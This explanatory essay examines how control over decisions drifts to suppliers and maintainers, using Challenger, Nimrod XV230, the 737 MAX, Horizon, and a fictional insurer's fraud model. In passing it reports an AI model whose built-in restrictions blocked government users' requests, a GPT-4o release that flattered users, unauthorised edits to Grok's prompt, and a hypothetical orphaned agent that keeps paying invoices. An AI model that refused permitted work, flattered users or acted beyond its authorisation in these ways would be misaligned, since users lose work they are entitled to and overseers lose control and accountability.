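Inquiries examine only organisations that had an accident, so they miss those where people broke the rules and nothing happened. If 90% of teams were breaking some rule on any given day, investigators would find a broken rule in about 90% of accidents, even if the breaches had caused none of them. Rasmussen similarly wrote that after an accident it is easy to find someone who has violated a formal rule by following established practice.

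On the night before the Challenger launch, managers looked at the temperatures of past flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at anything from 53°F to 75°F. They left out the flights without damage, which hid a strong relationship between temperature and damage. When the Presidential Commission included those flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

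Selection, which hid a danger in that case, can exaggerate the danger of drift. Nobody has a record, comparable to the accident reports, of the ordinary days when people safely ignored a procedure. The studies of nuclear operators suggest that there are a great many such days, and that some departures improve on the procedure. The accident reports are good evidence that drift can lead to disaster and of how it does so, but they give no estimate of how often this happens. An insurer would be wrong to conclude from them that every missing form is the start of a catastrophe.

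Hindsight creates a different distortion. Once investigators know that an O-ring failed, they can pick the relevant memos out of thousands and line them up in order. On the night of the decision, the evidence was mixed. Boisjoly thought that cold made the damage worse, but a flight launched at 75°F also had soot behind a ring. Lucas and others testified that they would have objected if they had known more, but they said so after seven people had died. Lucas acknowledged that he had the advantage of the testimony he had heard that week.

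Documents written before the accidents show that some of the people closest to the drift saw it at the time, which partly answers the objection that it is a product of hindsight. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October another Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!" NASA's safety advisory panel wrote in May 1995 that describing the shuttle as mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

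It is harder to say whether their superiors should have recognised these warnings as the important ones. Garcia's letter, for example, was about cross-checking at Kennedy and did not mention the foam that destroyed Columbia. To judge whether NASA's leaders ignored an unusually clear warning, we would need to know how many equally alarming letters they received about dangers that never materialised.

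## How buying a system hands over the decision

Over about a decade, NASA lost many of the people who could question its contractors. An organisation that buys an AI system may never have employed such people, which is often why it buys one. The fictional insurer has its own data team, but a smaller rival might have none and buy a fraud model from a software company. The rival's claims director would have to decide whether the model is good enough to justify withholding customers' payouts, and almost everything the director could find out about it would come from the company selling it.

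### Evidence from the seller

The supplier sends a test report with correct figures: the model catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 4% of genuine ones, and 95% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. The supplier ran the model on 2,000 old claims, half of them fraudulent, and it flagged 800 fraudulent claims and 40 genuine ones.

The rival also receives 2,000 claims a week, but only 100 of them are fraudulent. The model flags 80 of those, plus 4% of the other 1,900, which is 76. Only 51% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. The director expected about one flagged customer in twenty to be honest, but almost one in two is.

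The supplier tested the model honestly, since a set of claims with plenty of fraud in it is a sensible way to measure how well a model detects fraud. The director could find the problem by asking what share of the test claims were fraudulent, but only somebody who knows why that matters would ask. So the director finds no reason to refuse and signs, and the rival now uses the supplier's standard for "good enough". The claims reviewers with 43 seconds a file lacked time, but this director lacks the knowledge to spot the problem and could miss it even after a month with the report.

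An *intelligent customer* is a buyer that keeps enough knowledge in-house to question what its supplier says, even if it couldn't build the model itself. One analyst at the rival could have found the 51% by running the software on a few months of the company's own past claims.

Hazardous industries have a formal version of the supplier's report, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The operator, which bears the risk, is supposed to own the safety case. Lord Cullen, who investigated the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform, described a safety case as the means by which an operator demonstrates to itself that its activities are safe. The British military aviation regulator's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* warns that the method needs people who can challenge the argument as well as people who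 can write it, and that organisations often overlook the challengers. The regulator draws much of that guidance from a case in which the manufacturer wrote the argument and almost nobody challenged it.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received fire and smoke warnings. They sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire extinguishing system. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw XV230 explode. All 14 people on board died.

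The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. After two years' work, he concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during the refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The danger had built up in three steps. The aircraft's maker fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning system that kept the duct hot in flight, and in about 1989 it fitted the permanent refuelling equipment. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the crew flew the aircraft correctly, engineers had maintained it correctly, and the valve and duct worked as designed. Inspecting the parts would not have revealed the danger, so somebody had to think about the design as a whole.

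In September 2002, new regulations required military aircraft to have a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft is safe. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team managed the fleet and was formally responsible for deciding that it was safe. The team hired BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, to write the first two phases of the safety case, and kept the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, so on paper the builder, the owner and the checker were separate.

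Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that BAE Systems took four years over the work and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, took part, and very few knew that the safety case existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The Military Aviation Authority lists errors that the people at Kinloss could have corrected:

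| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment to detect and suppress fire protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition elsewhere |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

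BAE Systems also left much of the analysis undone. Haddon-Cave found in the Review's executive summary (republished by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*) that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ's representative had not been briefed properly and asked no intelligent questions, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task, also signed it off.

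The team then had to deal with the open hazards itself, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable", so the final misjudgement was the owner's. But the analysis it relied on lacked the relevant facts, and the team had not read the reports carefully enough to notice. Haddon-Cave concluded that the team "was sloppy and complacent and outsourced its thinking". Elsewhere in the Review he called its monitoring of the contract the "antonym of intelligent" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

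All three organisations assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly about the O-rings. When everyone already believes a system is safe, the safety case becomes paperwork, and leaving it to the manufacturer seems reasonable.

BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The objection has some basis. Enemy action cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the investigators worked from photographs and recording equipment. But the safety case contained errors wherever the fuel came from, because the compartment had no fire suppression.

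### Power that moved away from the people who knew

The Nimrod case only partly fits the theory that the best-informed party ends up deciding. Haddon-Cave also saw decisions and budgets move from people with direct working knowledge to "those sitting in warm offices back home". He thought the ministry had come to value general managers over specialist engineers. In this respect, power had moved up the ministry's own hierarchy, towards people who knew less.

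The Review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years after a defence review in 1998. It reorganised repeatedly, abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF and gave industry more of the work that people in uniform had done. In 1998 an airworthiness team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people, and that this threatened safety. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The leader of the Nimrod project team later said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him.

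The two movements reinforced each other. The ministry's knowledge of how the aircraft behaved in practice was at Kinloss, and the project team had lost touch with it, so the team had little basis for challenging what BAE Systems wrote. BAE Systems knew the design but not the leaks or the worn insulation. It gained influence because it produced the documents, even though it was poorly informed about some of the facts that mattered. An AI supplier could be in the same position if it knows its model thoroughly but has never met the customers the model will assess.

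Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones in-house, with the people who fly and repair the aircraft taking a major part. The Military Aviation Authority explains that in civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part, and that this works because civil flying takes place in stable, well-understood conditions. The civil system has a very good safety record, but it also produced the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

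### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is in a similar position to a buyer when it decides whether an airliner design is safe, because most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. The law allows it to let a manufacturer's employees inspect and approve work on its behalf. The FAA chose to delegate work this way at Boeing and recorded the delegation. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. Boeing paid and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the arrangement.

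The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted on a reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Wrong readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The pilots lost control of both aircraft, and 346 people died.

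The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the FAA had first kept the approval of MCAS for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but information about it reached separate groups in the agency in pieces, and few people could see what the whole system did. Boeing had originally designed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In the same period a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change.

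The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic", which made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, although in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and thought the result would have been catastrophic. The committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about that test, and none of them told the agency. Like the "Tolerable" rating for hazard H73, the "major" rating determined how much further anyone would look, but did not reflect what the people with the relevant experience knew.

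Those employees answered to both Boeing and the FAA, but only Boeing paid them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. So the employees doing the delegated work had the knowledge, but it did not reach the FAA, which was responsible for the decision.

Expertise within the FAA would not have solved everything. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. By then the FAA knew about MCAS, so keeping the aircraft in service was its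 own decision, much as averaging became the Australian social security department's decision once it knew what the Robodebt software did.

Not everyone blamed delegation. After the crashes, the US Department of Transportation appointed a committee, which reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and needed improvement, not replacement. The system's defenders could point out that no US passenger airline had had a fatal crash since February 2009. That record covers thousands of approvals by manufacturers' employees, and the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do them all itself. But a good record for the whole system gave the FAA no particular reason to trust a new use of the tail that relied on one sensor and that its own specialists had never properly examined.

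### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office relied on a supplier's word to prosecute people. Its Horizon accounting system, built and run by the technology company Fujitsu, recorded sales in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, could not examine the system to show that the money had never been missing. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015.

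The Post Office could do little to check Horizon. It could ask Fujitsu for detailed records of what had happened in a branch, but its contract limited how many it could request for free, and its investigators often worked without them. When defendants blamed the computer, Fujitsu's engineers testified that it was reliable. In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied that such remote changes were possible.

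As with Robodebt, dependence on the builder explains the earlier years better than the later ones. The Post Office relied on Fujitsu, but in 2013 a barrister advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had failed to mention software errors he knew about. The Post Office did not tell the people already convicted in its prosecutions.

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, leads the public inquiry. The first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and left the details of who had done what for later. But he was already satisfied that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce false figures. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) has tracked the government's response to his recommendations since March 2026, most recently in October.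 In June a parliamentary committee urged Fujitsu to make an immediate interim payment to the victims. Courts and ministers are still working out how much the supplier should pay.

### When the supplier can change the product

A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet can change the model for all its customers in an afternoon, whereas BAE Systems could not alter a Nimrod aircraft overnight without anybody at RAF Kinloss noticing. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, and later withdrew it. Employers whose staff used ChatGPT for work had approved neither change.

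Model updates can break things that the buyer has tested. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on identical questions. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Those models are obsolete and a business would not use this task, but an update could make a deployer's tested prompt less effective in the same way.

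Many suppliers now let customers choose a dated version that stays fixed until the supplier retires it. This helps a lot, because the director at the insurer's smaller rival could approve one version and know that it will still be assessing claims next month. But the supplier decides when to retire that version, and the rival will then have to approve another. If the rival has no one to repeat the tests, it will probably accept the supplier's word that the new model is better, which may be true on average but false for flood claims.

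A supplier can also decide questions for its customers through its terms of use. Suppose it forbids them to refuse an insurance claim unless a person has reviewed it. The director might have wanted to automate small refusals but now cannot. Policyholders may well be better off, and the rival agreed to the rule when it signed the contract. This is closer to delegation than to drift, provided somebody at the rival read the terms and the supplier cannot change them on its own.

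AI agents add to the buyer's dependence on the supplier because they act as well as advise. The rival might use an agent that reads a claim, writes to the customer, orders a survey and pays. The supplier's platform sets defaults for which of these steps need a person's approval, and it keeps the log of what the agent did. If the log records each payment but not the documents the agent read beforehand, the director can tell the ombudsman what happened but not why. The evidence about the supplier's product again comes from the supplier, so DeBardeleben's rule that the process proposing an action should not be its only auditor applies here too. The rival can set its own approval limits and copy the logs to its own computers if the platform allows it, but it has to do so before the first complaint.

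Even an attentive buyer may not learn of a system's risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why. A firm further up the supply chain may keep a risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created one. The risk may also arise only when components from several firms work together, and appear only once somebody uses the result. The paper is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how often each of these happens. The third closely resembles the case of the Nimrod aircraft, where a duct, an air-conditioning system and a refuelling modification became deadly in combination.

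### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred an AI company from its supply chain because it objected to the control the company kept over its system. Most buyers who dislike a supplier's terms negotiate or find another supplier.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the events from the appeal court's opinion. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept this term within three days, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined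 that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and his department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

The case for the department is that the government should have the last word on a military operation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the court's observation that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract ruled out using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by the conservative America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military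 uses. Unlike a company's executives, a defence secretary answers to the president, Congress and the courts for those uses.

Part of Anthropic's argument to the appeal court is that the decision leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but instead used a rarely invoked law. The government initially told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

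The courts have reached different conclusions because the government relied on two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it was challenging one designation in Washington and another in California. The California court blocked the California designation in March while the lawsuit continued, then set it aside in August, calling the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

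On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. The majority held that the department had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's support for regulating AI, and that national security risks were for the president and the secretary to weigh. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

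These rulings decide whether the government may exclude a supplier in this way, but not how much control a builder ought to keep. A buyer can read, dispute and reject a restriction in a contract, as the department did. A restriction inside the model is harder to judge beforehand, because the buyer may learn its exact limits only when a request fails. At a hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That gives a military buyer reason to worry about Anthropic's restrictions, though a model sold without any restrictions would be a black box too.

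A builder's veto can be valuable. The Challenger crew might have lived if Morton Thiokol's managers had stood by their engineers' objection to the launch. That objection concerned whether the boosters would work, which a builder is well placed to judge. But Anthropic's two terms also limit what a customer may do with a product that works, and a builder has no special knowledge that settles that question. Both sides knew which decisions Anthropic had kept and could fight over them because they were in writing, so this is not a case of drift, whoever is right.

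### Developers who think the decision is someone else's

Anthropic is unusual in claiming responsibility for how customers use its product. Many developers say they are not responsible for how their work is used. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their role or their power to address. They worked on components that other people would combine into products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the result as a diffusion of responsibility, in which people take responsibility only for what they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

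In interviews for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), developers disagreed about who was accountable for decisions that followed an AI system's recommendations. Some said they were not accountable because they had no control over the system after handing it over. "Whether the [system] works in 10 years, it's not under our control," one said. Developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) placed the main responsibility on the user, however responsibly they themselves behaved, and believed that users were not technical enough to benefit from details of the system.

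These studies are small, rely on what people say about their work, and predate today's agents, whose suppliers stay involved after the sale. The developers are also partly right, because an engineer who improves a general document-reading tool cannot know that an insurer will use it on flood claims. It would be strange to hold that engineer responsible for the insurer's cut-off.

Still, the interviews suggest that builders are not seeking power. A supplier can in practice make a decision while sincerely believing that the customer made it. This is more likely when the supplier believes that users would not understand the details, because it then has a reason to leave out information the customer would need. At the insurer's rival, the supplier's engineer might never mention that half of the test claims were fraudulent, assuming that a claims director has no use for such details and has staff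 to check them. The director has no such staff, and assumes that the engineer would have mentioned anything important.

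## How running and repairing the system confers control

The people who keep a system working after a director signs for it can gain a kind of control that isn't written in any contract. The French sociologist Michel Crozier explained this effect in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, using evidence from factories. He began studying the plants of the French state tobacco monopoly in 1956, according to Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024).

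The monopoly made Gauloises and Gitanes cigarettes in 14 factories under an office in Paris. Kuty (1997), in *L’analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*, retells the case in detail. The Paris office set the output it expected from the machines. When a worker was absent, the supervisor had to ask for volunteers in order of seniority and, if there were none, send the most junior person. The rules left supervisors very little to decide.

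Machines still broke down without warning. Only the maintenance workers, about a dozen in a workshop with 60 to 120 production workers, had the right to repair them. Some supervisors may have been just as capable of making repairs, but the maintenance workers insisted on the rule that reserved the work for them. They hid the machine plans and taught each other repair techniques on the job. Production workers lost pay if they fell below 85% of the output norm, even when a breakdown was the cause. A slow repair therefore cut their wages, and no rule set how quickly the maintenance workers had to finish.

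Maintenance workers had no formal say over production, but their power soured relations in the workshop. Among production workers, 75% said they got on well with the person who maintained their own machine, but fewer were as positive about maintenance workers in general. Crozier took this as a sign of hostility that production workers found hard to express. Supervisors and maintenance workers were openly hostile to each other, though a third of the supervisors declined to answer a question about the maintenance workers' competence.

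Crozier argued that when rules make nearly everything predictable, whoever controls a remaining source of uncertainty has power over the people it affects. The fewer such sources there are, the more power each one gives. Managers tend to respond to this power with more rules and more central control, which can further strengthen the experts who hold it.

Michel Crozier acknowledged that his model rested on French data. An insurer can also move a data scientist to another team or hire a second one, which was much harder in the state tobacco monopoly he studied because of its rigid rules on recruitment and job categories. The comparison with AI depends on whether anyone else can do the repairs.

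### Where discretion gathers around an algorithm

Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) extended Crozier's argument to algorithms in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*. They argue that automation moves discretion to the places where people remain uncertain about how the algorithm works or what to do with its results. They distinguish this uncertainty from risk, which can be given a probability. The insurer's fraud model deals with risk when it gives a claim a 30% probability of fraud. A kind of claim that was not in the model's training data creates uncertainty, because nobody can calculate its probability of fraud.

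People other than the builders can resolve the uncertainty. In American courts, judges decided how much weight to give a risk score because the law had no tradition of treating such scores as evidence. In Los Angeles, software ranked homeless people for housing based on their survey answers. Staff at different agencies recorded answers differently and judged applicants partly by their attitude. On crowdwork platforms, where software accepts or rejects small online jobs, workers shared information privately to learn which answers the software would accept.

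Pääkkönen and colleagues compare the Los Angeles staff to the tobacco monopoly's maintenance workers, because the ranking could not run without the data the staff supplied. They extend the comparison to anyone who corrects or maintains the program. Their essay reinterprets three cases they chose from other people's research to illustrate the theory, so it doesn't test how often discretion moves this way. But it does suggest looking for the person colleagues ask when the system produces a result nobody understands.

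### From pilot to routine at the insurer

At the fictional insurer, that person works in the data team. The fraud model began as a six-month trial on 1,000 of the 10,000 claims the company received each week. It referred about 30 a week, and two data scientists reviewed each one with an investigator. Nobody decided who would handle complaints, because there were hardly any. The trial caught more fraud than the investigators' rules of thumb, so in the seventh month the company applied the model to every claim. The managers approved a budget for the extra computing but never discussed a handover.

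The London School of Innovation (LSI) describes such a company as carrying production risk with "pilot-grade accountability". It suggests that a pilot has become a product once a failure could cause material financial loss, a report to the regulator or sustained harm to customers. It says an operational owner should then take over from the project team, with arrangements for monitoring, incidents and changes. The test is sensible, though LSI offers no evidence on how many companies apply it. The insurer passed the threshold when the number of customers made to wait for their money rose from 30 a week to 300.

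In the eighth month, a woman complains that the company is holding back payment for a burst pipe. The complaints staff can see that her claim scored 86 but not why, so they phone the data team. A data scientist reads the logs and finds that the score was high because the names on the policy and the bank account differ. The customer has just married. The data scientist marks the claim as cleared, and the company pays her that afternoon.

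This is good service and probably the right result, but the person who decided the claim has no authority over claims under company policy. The complaints staff remember that the data team solved the problem in an hour, while the claims director's office usually takes a week, so from then on they phone the data team first.

Suppose 120 of the 300 customers referred each week are honest. Fifteen of them complain, and the data team clears ten within a day. The other 110 honest customers wait for an investigator. After a few months, the team tires of clearing the same kinds of claim by hand and writes a rule that ignores a mismatched name if the customer has recently married. Two years later there are 40 such rules. The team also labels the claims it cleared as genuine when it retrains the model, so its judgements affect the scores of customers who never complained.

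Nobody at the insurer has written a policy on exceptions, but the 40 rules amount to one. They reflect the problems of people who complain, who may be more confident or have more free time than those who wait. The claims director might well approve every rule but has never seen the list, and nobody outside the data team can ask why newly married customers have a rule and customers who share a bank account with an adult child do not.

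Only the data team can read the database that holds the logs. This gives it the same advantage over its colleagues that the maintenance workers gained by hiding their machine plans, although the data team has hidden nothing. Musselin notes that a strategy in Crozier's sense is rarely conscious, since the analyst reconstructs it afterwards from what people do. The data scientists may see themselves as helping out.

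Systems built on language models can also be repaired through their "harness". The software architects whom van Heesch and colleagues brought together used this word for everything around the model, including its instructions, the company's standards and the checks on its output. They expected much of the engineering work to move there. One participant said of people who create software by describing it to an AI that "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". The harness needs constant upkeep as models and company standards change. The participants knew of no established way to test its quality except by judging the system's output, so even the person maintaining it may not know which decisions a repair has altered.

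### Answering without a mandate

Once colleagues are used to taking their complaints to the data team, they start to expect it to answer for the results. In the third year, the insurer cuts its investigators' budget. They can now handle only 200 claims a week, but the model still refers 300. After ten weeks, a backlog of 1,000 claims has added five weeks to everybody's wait.

Customers blame the algorithm, and the complaints staff send them to the people who run it. The quarterly board report lists the average wait under "fraud model", next to the name of the head of the data team, because the team supplies the figure. The board asks the head of the team to shorten the wait, but the team did not choose the budget cut and cannot reverse it.

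The team does control the cut-off, and raises it until the model refers only 150 claims a week. The backlog disappears in 20 weeks, but half of the claims that would once have gone to an investigator now go straight to payment, including some that are fraudulent. The board never decided to pay more fraudulent claims, but it asked the wrong person to account for the wait, which gave that person a reason to make the decision.

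The head of the data team could have replied that the wait was the claims director's responsibility. But nobody else can explain the figures, and the reply might sound like an excuse. The team may also welcome the responsibility, because it enjoys its new importance or hopes for a bigger budget.

The architects in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion insisted that a person must always answer for what an AI does, but they were less sure that one person could do so for a very large system. One participant suggested that either the AI's supplier could compensate people for the damage or the organisation could employ enough staff to oversee the system properly. The insurer has neither arrangement, since it built the model itself and has just cut the number of people who check the model's results.

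### When the builder leaves

The data scientist who wrote most of the 40 rules eventually takes a job elsewhere. Rule 23 clears any water damage claim from one postcode in January. It dates from a burst water main in the model's first winter, but nobody wrote that down. Deleting it might delay genuine claims, and keeping it might let fraudulent ones through. The rest of the team leaves it alone because nothing has gone wrong yet.

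The claims director formally owns the system and has the right to delete rule 23, but has no basis for deciding whether to. Control did not return to the director when the builder left, because the knowledge behind the rule was lost. In effect, the former employee still decides the claims it covers. Some Dutch agencies had reached a similar position with programs so old and so often amended that even their IT experts could not extract the rules.

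A team can lose its understanding of a system even if nobody leaves. Van Heesch and colleagues call this "cognitive debt". It builds up when people accept an AI's decisions without thinking them through, or consider them too briefly to remember them later. When an AI agent asks for confirmation many times a day, people click through as they would on a cookie banner. If the insurer's data team lets a coding agent write rules 41 to 80, the team could be no better able to explain them than rule 23, even though the people who had them written still work there. One participant also worried that people now ask an AI instead of a colleague, so experienced staff no longer pass on what they know.

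Other participants were less worried. One thought a team could be just as responsible for a component without knowing how it works inside, provided the component is self-contained and its behaviour can be measured from outside. Measuring from outside works less well for rule 23, because the insurer tracks neither the claims the rule clears nor how many of them are genuine. Teams also keep short records of important design decisions, which are more useful with coding agents because the agents rely on them between sessions. For rule 23, a one-line note about the water main would have been enough.

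Abandoned AI agents can do more than abandoned rules because they go on acting. Suppose the departing data scientist had set up an agent that emails repair firms and pays their invoices of up to £500, using the data scientist's own account. If the IT department closes the account, the repair firms go unpaid. If the department reopens the account to fix this, the agent goes on spending the company's money under the name of someone who no longer works there.

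There is little sound evidence on how many agents run like this. Companies that sell software for finding and managing agents have a commercial reason to publish large counts, and the customers whose systems they scan may have more trouble than most. The counts can also mix different problems. One agent may lack an owner only because somebody left a field blank in a register, even though the engineer who runs it is easy to find. Another may have a named owner who has never looked at it. The case of the agent with the invented human identity shows that an agent can have no traceable owner at all, but we can't tell from a single case how often that happens. Activity records, if kept, can help trace the people behind an agent.

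### The changes to Grok's prompt

The departed data scientist's account gave an agent access that nobody had authority to use. Two incidents in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed that current employees can also have access that goes beyond their authority. Both involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok.

In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said on X that an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had recently joined from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that the company reversed the change once users pointed it out,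 and that Musk was never involved.

On this account, one employee had the access to change what Grok told the public but not the authority to do so. Babuschkin did not say whose approval the employee needed, although he wished the person had spoken to him first. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change the prompt without review, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Babuschkin argued that the system was "working as it should" because the company kept its prompts open. He was partly right, since users caught the change because they could see the prompt. But this means the first people known to have checked the new instruction were members of the public, after it was live.

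On 14 May, Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. It said that the change had violated the company's policies and that somebody had circumvented the existing review process for prompts. So xAI had a review process by May, but someone with access to the prompt could still get round it.

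This time the company gave the explanation through its official account and named nobody. xAI had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an employee. VentureBeat noted that Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa and that the motive remained unclear. Without a name or a record of the change, outsiders could not verify the company's claim that it was unauthorised. Grok also produced a reply blaming "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who edited its instructions.

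xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, the company blamed another passage in the prompt. The software developer Simon Willison found that this passage did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so the people running Grok controlled the record of what they had done as well as the prompt itself.

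Other companies might have had similar incidents that nobody outside noticed. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind as offering no transparency about the system prompts of their most advanced models. xAI's lapses are so well documented partly because it let the public see more.

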